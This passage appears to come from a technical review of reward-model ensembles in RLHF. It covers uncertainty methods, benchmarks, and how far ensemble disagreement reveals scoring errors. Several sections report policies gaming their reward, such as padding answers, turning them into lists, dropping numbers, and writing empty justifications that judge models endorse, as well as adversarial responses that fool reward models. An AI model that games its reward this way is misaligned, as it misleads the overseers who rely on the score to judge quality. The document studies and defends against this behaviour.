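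The same study found that the models' probabilities were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with model size and more data. The models' average confidence was therefore a good estimate of their accuracy, but the ensemble's variance did not reliably show which predictions were wrong, much as with ensemble A in the ten-pair example.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Finetuning needs little data because it keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Most earlier work on uncertainty used networks trained from scratch, which start out more varied. Gleave and Irving note that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that a similar method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks they tested.

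This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it with several pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues found greater disagreement between pretraining runs, which is consistent with the explanation, but more disagreement helps only if it occurs where the scores are wrong.

The study has other limits. It covered only summarisation, where random choice may be hard to beat, and its largest model agreed with the raters on only about 65% of the test comparisons. The oracle was also trained on the human comparisons, so the study's ground truth included any bias in them.

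### Later results from active learning

Several later studies have found that uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed, although usually in combination with something else. The closest follow-up, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), used the same summary data and trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Choosing pairs by the ensemble's disagreement alone again did no better than random choice on the Reddit summaries, even with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, but it did help on the news summaries.

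Melo and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy. When they chose a batch of new pairs by disagreement alone, only about 70% of its prompts were distinct. They added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, and the combined method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on the news summaries. Both the disagreement and the new term contributed. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the earlier failure, because Gleave and Irving chose each pair from a fresh random sample of 16.

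Researchers at Google DeepMind report larger gains from choosing which responses to compare, rather than choosing among existing pairs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a substantial benefit from a form of Thompson sampling that draws two responses, each according to its probability of being the best. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The system then requests a preference between the two responses for which the predicted choice probability varies most across 100 reward heads.

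For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair of answers with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between the first two would be more informative. The system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard RLHF with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from updating the reward model and policy continually as labels arrive, which helped even without the variance. A larger reward model simulated the raters, so the experiment did not include real human disagreement.

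High variance is not always the best criterion for choosing which pairs of responses to label, however. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on responses from 30 language models, including one that takes the pair with the greatest uncertainty. The best methods used uncertainty to look for pairs with a large difference in quality, and they matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels.

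In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), active selection improved win rate little or not at all over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Active selection relied on the randomness of the policy's output and the size of the reward margin, so the result is only indirect evidence about variance across reward models.

The evidence that variance can help with collecting labels is better than it was in 2022. But active learning is only an indirect test of whether variance identifies errors, because its success also depends on the diversity of the chosen pairs and on how much a new label teaches the model about other responses. Variance could improve active learning by picking out informative pairs and still be low for many wrong scores.

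### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates directly, using human and AI preferences as the reference. It compares four of the methods described earlier: the ensemble of 20 small heads, the ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout on a DPO model, and the Bayesian linear head.

The base models are Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already finetuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested the trained models on RewardBench. They used the LoRA ensemble and dropout only with models of up to 4 billion parameters, because these methods need more compute.

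Each method gives each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the researchers form an interval from r − βu to r + βu. They count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. For example, the prediction is confident if one interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and the other from 0.2 to 1.0, but not if the second runs from 0.8 to 1.6. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

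The ranking score combines these rates with the accuracy, a:

score = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa)

CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates. With α = 0, the score compares how often right predictions are confident with how often wrong predictions are confident, so accuracy alone does not raise it. With α = 1, the score is CT − CF. The researchers chose α = 0.2 as a compromise.

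A hypothetical set of 100 pairs shows how the score behaves. Suppose three models all get 80 pairs right and 20 wrong:

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty concentrated on mistakes | 60 | 5 | 0.58 |
| No uncertainty at all | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Confident on a random half | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

The score correctly ranks the model with the most useful uncertainty first. But a model that is always certain scores 0.40 because it is accurate, so a positive score does not show that the uncertainty is informative. A constant uncertainty u could also score well, because the confident predictions would then be those with large reward margins, which are usually right more often than small-margin ones. To measure what the variance adds, a developer could replace every u with the average u and see how far the score falls.

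The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets.

*RewardUQ* concludes that initialisation and model size have the greatest effect, more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. The benefit was greatest for the Bayesian linear head and the head ensemble, which keep the language model frozen and so depend on its embedding. When started from the general Qwen3 models, these two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the language model to the task.

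Most earlier studies started from general language models and could probably have improved their results by starting from a reward model. However, a variance computed on a frozen Skywork embedding leaves out any uncertainty that remained after training on the first 26 million pairs. For example, the variance from the Bayesian linear head reflects only the new pairs.

The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. This fits Kirsch's finding that disagreement shrinks in wide classifiers, although *RewardUQ* did not test whether the cause was the same. The calibration results are less clear. The smaller models gave more probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their more certain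 predictions.

Most of the models had a calibration error below 0.10. The researchers also checked the bounds on each preference probability, derived from the reward intervals. The error of these bounds was usually below 0.04, although it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Wide intervals make a low bound error easy to achieve, since bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong. The researchers also favoured calibration when choosing training settings, because they excluded settings that exceeded a limit on either error before ranking the rest by score.

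*RewardUQ* averages its measures over RewardBench's categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning) before calculating the ranking score, so a method could score well overall while its uncertainty estimates fail in one category. More importantly, the benchmark's responses are fixed and do not come from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward models under test. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to measure the uncertainty without the other influences on a training run. Their results can help a developer choose methods to try, but do not show whether the variance will rise on the overrated responses that an optimised policy finds.

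### Error among the least uncertain half

A simpler test is to discard the half of the responses with the highest uncertainty and measure the error on the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this test to compare their method, UARM, with dropout, ensembles and others. UARM predicts several quantiles of a response's rating and uses them to form an interval, which is adjusted on held-out data so that it contains the rating about 90% of the time. The width of the interval serves as the uncertainty.

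The reference is a rating in one of three public datasets. HelpSteer rates helpfulness, UltraFeedback rates overall quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF rates the severity of harm. The table gives the mean squared error on the half that each method kept. The last column gives R² for UltraFeedback, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Half kept | HelpSteer error | UltraFeedback error | PKU-SafeRLHF error | UltraFeedback R² |
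|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 | 0.563 |
| Least uncertain by dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 | 0.607 |
| Least uncertain by ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 | 0.632 |
| Least uncertain by UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 | 0.794 |

Every method had a lower error than random selection, and UARM had the lowest on all three datasets. But the drop in squared error overstates the improvement. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble reduced squared error by 68%, while R² rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. These figures imply that ratings in the half the ensemble selected had a variance of about 1.3, compared with 3.4 in a random half. The ensemble mostly selected responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict, and its predictions explained only a slightly larger share of the variation in those ratings.

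The methods also differ in how they predict the rating, so a low error may come from better predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates. Comparing each method's error on the half of the responses with its lowest predicted variance to its error on all the responses would separate the two.

UARM's interval describes the spread of ratings for similar responses, so its width also reflects aleatoric uncertainty. All the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses. The 90% guarantee requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the held-out data, and a policy in training breaks this condition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable, and they leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning for future work.

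### What a pass on each test justifies

All of these tests need a reference from outside the ensemble, because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. With such a reference, a developer can draw the following conclusions:

| Result | What it justifies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are calibrated on familiar pairs | Using average confidence to estimate accuracy on similar pairs | Which predictions are wrong |
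| Variance is higher on shifted responses than on familiar ones | Flagging batches of unfamiliar responses for inspection | Whether their scores are wrong |
| Variance ranks errors on familiar responses | Filtering individual scores on similar responses | Whether the ranking survives distribution shift |
| Variance ranks errors within a shifted set | Filtering individual scores under that kind of shift | Other shifts, and responses optimised for a high score |
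| Choosing labels by variance beats random choice | Using variance to collect preferences for that task | Whether a low-variance score is accurate |
| Variance ranks errors on an optimised policy's responses | Using variance to filter or penalise that policy's scores | Later policies, and errors that the reference shares |

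## What happens to disagreement when a policy is trained on the score

As a policy trains on the score, the members of an ensemble might disagree more about its increasingly unfamiliar responses, which would give a warning. But the policy might instead settle on responses that all the members overrate, and then the variance could stay low.

Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of both in *Helping or Herding?* (2023, revised 2024), using models that are small by current standards.

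### Agreement on familiar data, disagreement on the chosen responses

The study's reward models, five finetuned from each of five pretraining runs, were versions of T5, a family of Google language models. There was a separate set of 25 at each size for each of three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts
- continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant
- summarising news articles without adding anything the article does not support

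For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences, and for the third, from labels that record whether one text follows from another.

On familiar data, the models were almost equally accurate on all three tasks, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think they were interchangeable.

They differed much more once one of them chose the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of n Reddit summaries, then asked how the other models scored its pick. These are the average scores at the largest size:

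| Model that scores the pick | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the pick | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 0.67 | 1.16 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first and last rows grows from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64, but it hardly changes as a proportion of the improvement. Models from different pretraining runs register about 76% of the improvement that the picking model registers at both values of n. Best-of-n therefore seems to widen the gap by selecting harder on scores that were imperfectly correlated from the start, rather than by reaching a region where the correlation breaks down.

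The models also often picked different summaries. When choosing from 16, two models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 40% of the time, and two from the same run did 57% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance.

Models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of 64 59% of the time at 220 million parameters, but 43% of the time at 3 billion. Kirsch's results on wide classifiers might suggest that larger models would agree more, although agreement on the top summary is a different measure from variance.

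In their reinforcement learning experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on a single reward model's score. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for models from different pretraining runs. Part of the fall may have occurred because training made each policy's five summaries more alike. Smaller differences in quality are harder to rank consistently, so the correlation would fall even if the models' errors were no larger than before.

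### What an ensemble gains

If the members overrate different responses, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by comparing the highest-scoring of 64 Reddit summaries with an ordinary summary from the same policy. At the largest size, the highest-scoring summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the average of a pretrain ensemble.

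The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. The researchers therefore also checked the results with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. In this check, ensembles again did better than single models on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on the Reddit summaries, but not on the assistant's answers.

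Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, and there the limits of averaging become visible. The table gives the larger T5 model's average score for policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models:

| KL penalty strength β | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
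| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling at β = 0.05. The pretrain ensemble delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the policy trained on the pretrain ensemble was still improving at β = 0.025.

### Changes that the whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the average score of a pretrain ensemble and, for comparison, on each member's score alone. They looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data.

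On the assistant task, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary that leaves out a number cannot get it wrong, so a reward model trained only to check factual support has not been trained to penalize the omission.

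In most of these cases, the policies trained on single members changed in the same direction as the policy trained on the ensemble. The study infers that the members all reward the features concerned. It gives the individual scores for one such response, a wordy answer that does not address the user's question, and all of them are positive. But it does not report the variance on these responses in general, so the claim that variance stays low on them is an inference from the policies' behaviour.

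The inference is weakest for lists. Only three of the five single-member policies reached about 50%, so the other two members may have rewarded lists less, and the variance may have risen. The evidence that something went wrong is that the raters' choices show no preference for lists, but a list is not necessarily a worse answer.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used judges that had less in common than the members of a pretrain ensemble. They trained a policy on school mathematics problems and asked four language models from different developers whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes" across the four models, one of which was the policy being trained. They used no preference data.

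Accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, just as it had with a single judge. The policy had learned to write empty justifications, such as declaring its answer the only logical conclusion, and most of the judges endorsed them. Using judges from different developers, with different pretraining data, did not remove this weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding theoretical result that, as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one favoured by the average reward of the ensemble's members, including any bias in that average.

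### How variance can rise while a policy exploits shared errors

The two findings of *Helping or Herding?* come from different training objectives. Disagreement grew on responses that a single reward model had selected. The lists and long summaries also appeared when the policy was trained on the average score of five reward models.

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and only the plain answer is good:

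| Response | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Strange text | 5.0, 0.5, 0.0, −0.5, 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Padded answer | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.16 |

A policy trained on the first model alone moves towards the strange text, which the other four models score differently. A policy trained on the mean moves towards the padded answer, which has the same standard deviation as the plain answer. Averaging removes the incentive to exploit the error that the variance could detect, but the error that the variance cannot detect remains.

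In practice, variance rises even when the policy is trained on the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured it during reinforcement learning with five reward models of 44 million parameters each. The variance almost tripled over the run (the standard deviation rose by a factor of about 1.7). When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5.

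Disagreement can rise like this even when every member scores the new responses higher than the old ones. Suppose the five models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to the score for each extra paragraph. Ten extra paragraphs raise the mean by 10 and the standard deviation by 1.6, because the models differ in how much they reward length. Even the mean minus one standard deviation rises by 8.4.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between two reward models to search for bad responses. Searching for disagreement alone could find responses to which both models gave high but different scores. They therefore trained a policy to write responses that the first model scored high and the second scored low. The method succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the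 responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicted quality in a simulated setting where a larger reward model supplied the true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary responses and −0.70 on the adversarial ones. The −0.70 is partly an artifact of their measure, which subtracts a multiple of the second model's score, and that score itself tracks quality. Still, the contrast suggests that very large disagreement is a useful warning, but that small differences in disagreement are of little use for ranking ordinary responses.

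### Is distance from the decision boundary the cause?

Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model scores two answers about equally, but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because optimisation pushes the policy's responses away from the boundary into a region where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. They suspect that other methods that are not distance-aware, such as Monte Carlo dropout, have the same weakness.

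Their data fit this explanation but do not test it, because the paper does not report how far the altered responses were from the training data or the variance of the reward models' scores on them. Some of the changes also have a simpler explanation. In the Reddit data, raters preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the source text. All the reward models could have learned this weak pattern correctly, and the policy then greatly exaggerated it. This does not explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

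A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by reformatting ordinary answers as lists, without changing their content, and recording how each member's score changes. If all the scores rise, the members share a bias toward lists even close to the training data.

An experiment in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* comes closer to testing distance. Every ten steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers recorded the reward model's score, the score of a larger model used as the truth, and several measures of uncertainty. One measure, computed from the reward model's embedding with a formula much like the Bayesian linear head's, rose as the gap between the two scores widened, on both assistant answers and Reddit summaries. On the summaries, disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise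 steadily with the gap, and using five did not help.

This is some evidence that a distance-aware measure can rise where an ensemble's variance does not. However, the ensemble's models had 3 billion parameters and the model that supplied the score had 7 billion, so the ensemble did not measure disagreement about that model's errors. The comparison also uses averages over a training run, so anything that grows steadily as the policy changes, such as answer length or KL divergence, would correlate with a gap that grows over the same period. A stronger test would compare responses from the same step.

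### Spurious rewards in small environments

In a small environment, researchers can examine the learned reward everywhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The reward model was trained on comparisons of a first agent's behaviour while that agent was itself learning. The agent spent most of its time inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room.

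With so little data there, some reward models gave parts of the outside room higher rewards than anywhere inside. The first agent still behaved well. McKinney and colleagues then froze each reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

When the reward was the average of five reward models' outputs, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent, whose own performance hardly changed. This is probably because the separate networks have false peaks in different places. Averaging five independent errors more than halves their standard deviation, which often brings the peaks below the true reward of the inside room. Averaging should help less with language reward models that share pretraining and preferences, because their errors are less independent.

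The experiment used the ensemble's mean but not its variance. Its main lesson for monitoring is that a well-behaved policy does not show that its reward model is sound. In a second environment, a simulated running robot, the researchers gave the first agent more training between rounds of comparisons. That agent performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse, perhaps because the comparisons then contained mostly good behaviour. A developer who reuses a reward model for a new policy should therefore monitor the new run from the start, even if the variance stayed low in the first one. Both environments have simple true rewards, and extra training did not have this effect in the grid.

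### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo and colleagues compared disagreement directly with the gap between score and true performance. Their three policies had been under different amounts of pressure to stay near the starting policy, and they trained each one further on the average score of three reward models. A program checked the policies' answers to mathematics problems.

At each evaluation, they divided the average score by its initial value, did the same with accuracy, and subtracted the second ratio from the first. A positive result means that the score has grown faster than accuracy. They then added up the positive results over the run:

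| Earlier pressure to stay close | Mean standard deviation of the scores | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Both columns rise together, and Sahoo and colleagues conclude that pressure to stay close made the policies exploit the reward more. But from medium to high pressure, the gap more than tripled while the standard deviation rose by only 3%, so a developer watching the standard deviation would hardly have noticed the change.

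The gap is also doubtful. In the low-pressure run, it fell to about −3 million at one point, possibly because the policy got no answers right at the first evaluation. The formula divides by the initial accuracy plus a constant of roughly 0.0000001, which is there to avoid dividing by zero. If the initial accuracy was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would become a ratio of about 3 million. The accumulated gap leaves out negative values, so a run with this fault would get a low total almost regardless of how much the policy exploited the reward.

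Three points, apparently from one run each, cannot establish the statistically significant trend the paper reports. The paper gives no numbers for the correlation between disagreement and the gap within each run, describing it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Its abstract says the high-pressure policy's responses are closer to the reward models' training data, but its conclusion says they are further away. The study is too small and inconsistent to show whether variance tracks exploitation during training.

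### What to log during training

A developer can keep a fixed set of prompts, sample the policy's responses at regular intervals, and record:

- each member's score as well as the mean, since one score rising much faster than the rest suggests that the policy is exploiting that member
- the standard deviation of the reward difference between responses to the same prompt, as a multiple of its initial value
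- the same standard deviation for the highest-scoring responses, which an overall average can hide
- length, the share of lists, the amount of copied text, the number of figures and any stock phrases, alongside their values in the preferred and rejected training responses
- the KL divergence from the starting policy
- quality according to a reference outside the ensemble

Using reward differences removes the arbitrary offsets between ensemble members. The initial variance matters because, as Coste and colleagues found, noisy labels can raise the variance before the policy has changed. In the same experiments, the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels when the training objective penalised it. A flat variance is weaker evidence of safety in a run with this penalty, because the policy has been trained to keep the variance low.

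Where answers can be checked automatically, those checks are the best outside reference. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in each training run. With its proposed reward, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy for all 100 steps. Answers grew longer without any rise in reward, so longer answers are a reason to look more closely but do not prove exploitation. However, 100 steps is a short run, and over-optimisation may appear later.

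Giving the judge some correct answers can also prevent the failure. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable in long training runs. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

For open-ended responses, the reference has to be a human rater or another model. A model trained on the same preferences is a poor choice. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, PaLM 2 revealed more over-optimisation than the larger T5 reward model did. A judge from another model family may be unreliable too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found a rank correlation between two such judges of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Deciding which judge to trust requires at least some human ratings.

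The sample must be large enough to detect a decline in win rate. If the policy's responses beat the starting policy's about half the time, the win rate from 200 comparisons has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such checkpoints has a standard error of 5 points, so a real fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points.

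If the reward-model score is still rising, the variance and the outside reference can be read together:

| Variance | Outside reference | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The responses are less familiar but still improving |
| Rising | Falling | The policy is exploiting errors that differ between members, at least in size |
| Flat | Rising | There is no sign of exploitation yet |
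| Flat | Falling | The members probably share the error, and changes in length or format may show what it is |

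## Errors that all ensemble members share

When a policy learns a behavior that every ensemble member scores too highly, the variance can stay flat while the quality of the policy's outputs falls. The variance depends only on differences between the members' scores, so any error common to all of them cancels out. A better formula for the variance would not prevent this.

### Splitting the error in two

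Suppose K reward models score a response whose true quality is q, and that their scores are on a common scale with no constant offsets between them. The score from member j is

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u_j is the private error of member j. Suppose also that all these errors are independent of one another and average zero over the responses. Taking the mean of the K scores shrinks the private errors but leaves c as it was, so

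variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

To measure disagreement, we subtract the mean score from each member's score. Both q and c cancel, leaving only the differences between private errors. The average squared difference is then

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (K − 1)/K

The usual predictive variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, so its expected value is simply Var(u). Neither version contains c. The table compares two ensembles of five:

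| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the mean score's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Only private errors | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ensemble with only private errors has ten times the predictive variance of the ensemble with shared errors, but about one-fifth the error variance. With 50 members instead of five, the error variance would be 0.02 with only private errors and 1.002 with shared errors, so adding members helps much only when the errors are private.

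A shared error does harm only if it varies between responses to the same prompt. An equal error on every response leaves the ranking unchanged, but if every member overrates only the padded responses, those can rank above better ones. Such errors can come from the preference data, from pretraining, or from a wrong assumption about the form of the reward function, such as the assumption that reward keeps rising linearly with detail.

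Disagreement between ensemble members could still be a useful sign of shared error if responses with large member-specific errors also tended to have large shared ones. The algebra assumes no such link, and a developer would need an independent measure of quality to check for one.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to everything a developer could compute from the scores. Choose any amount h for each response, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

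r_j = (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j

The scores stay the same, so their mean, their variance, the correlations between members and the result of any weighting scheme do too. But the true quality and the shared error have changed.

In the earlier example, five reward models agreed closely on a score of 2 for a plain answer and 3 for a padded one. The padded answer may have a quality of 3, or it may have a quality of 1 and every member overrates it by 2. Both possibilities produce the same ten scores, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell which is true. Adding members would not help. The developer needs either outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise, and a wrong assumption would lead to a wrong conclusion.

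Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the error. The paper proves that counting the shared contradictions gives the best possible lower bound on shared error without labels. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone gave lower bounds of only 2% to 11%.

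### The effective number of members

If ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, an ensemble's effective size is

effective size = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

An ensemble's effective size is the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. In the split above, ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). The ensemble with only private errors has ρ = 0 and an effective size of 5, while the one with mostly shared errors has ρ = 0.91 and an effective size of 1.08. As K grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, averaging any number of members is no more accurate than averaging two with independent errors.

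An ensemble with a low effective size gains little from averaging, but it can still be good. Five excellent reward models that make the same rare mistakes have an effective size near 1, and they may still be better than five poor ones with independent errors. Estimating ρ requires the members' errors. The correlation between their scores is not a substitute, because the scores of good reward models are correlated through the true quality they all reflect.

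### How much best-of-n can exploit

The variance of the mean score's error describes an ordinary response, whereas best-of-n favours responses with positive errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much the chosen response's score overstates its quality:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln n)

Here v is the variance of the mean score's error, including the part that all members share. Any average offset the members have for the prompt adds to the limit.

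The proof starts from the fact that the error of the chosen response cannot exceed the largest error among the n candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then for any positive number λ the expected largest error is at most

(ln n)/λ + λv/2

The choice of λ that makes this smallest is √(2 ln n / v), which gives the limit above. For the two ensembles of five, the limits are:

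| Responses drawn (n) | Mostly shared errors (v = 1.02) | Only private errors (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 2.66 | 1.18 |
| 1,024 | 3.76 | 1.67 |

The limit grows slowly, by only 41% from 32 responses to 1,024. It also depends on v, which disagreement cannot supply.

A similar argument bounds the loss of quality. If the ensemble prefers a worse response to the best one available, their errors must differ by at least as much as their qualities do. The expected loss is therefore at most 2√(2v ln n). Any offset shared by all responses to the prompt cancels in the difference between errors.

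The theorem assumes that the errors average to zero over the distribution being searched and that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Candidates may depend on the scores of earlier candidates, as long as both conditions still hold given everything that came before. Training a policy can easily break these conditions, because the policy moves towards responses that the ensemble overrates on average. The limit therefore suits best-of-n with a fixed policy but gives no guarantee for reinforcement learning.

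Even when the assumptions hold, the limits are loose. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its limit.

### What an outside reference adds

The ensemble's mean score minus an outside reference, such as a human rating or another model's score, estimates the error, including the part that all members share.

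But the reference is also noisy. The developer subtracts the same reference from every member's score, so its noise shifts every member's measured error equally, as a shared error would. If the noise is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it raises the measured variance of the mean score's error by τ² but doesn't change the disagreement between members.

A reference that shares the ensemble's bias has the opposite effect, because the subtraction removes the shared error. For the two ensembles of five, the measured variance of the mean score's error would be:

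| Ensemble | Perfect reference | Reference with independent noise (τ² = 1) | Reference with the same shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1.02 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Only private errors | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A developer with a noisy reference would think the ensemble with only private errors had a serious shared error. If the reference shared the bias instead, the more dangerous ensemble would appear ten times safer than the other.

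Two references can remove the effect of noise. For each response, the developer measures the mean score's error against each reference, subtracts any constant offset, and multiplies the two results. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the noise averages out across responses, and the average product estimates the true variance of the mean score's error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single reference with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two such references gave 0.62.

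Independence is hard to guarantee in practice. An automatic checker and a model from outside the ensemble are more plausibly independent than two similar language models. Two human raters who work separately still share an error if both are swayed by the length of a response.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles drawn from five public reward models. Three were based on DeBERTa, an older language model, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. In one audit, two small policies generated up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts, and a Llama-based reward model served as the reference. An ensemble of four had an effective size of only about 1.5.

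That estimate depends on the Llama model's scores, which serve as the reference. Independent noise in those scores would make the members' errors look more correlated than they are, so the true effective size could be higher. It could be lower if the Llama model shared the members' biases.

The ensemble of four still did better than a single reward model. With 32 responses per prompt, the average overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

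A second audit used school mathematics problems and checked each answer by exact matching. It compared every subset of the five reward models on the same answers. Using all five instead of one raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overstatement.

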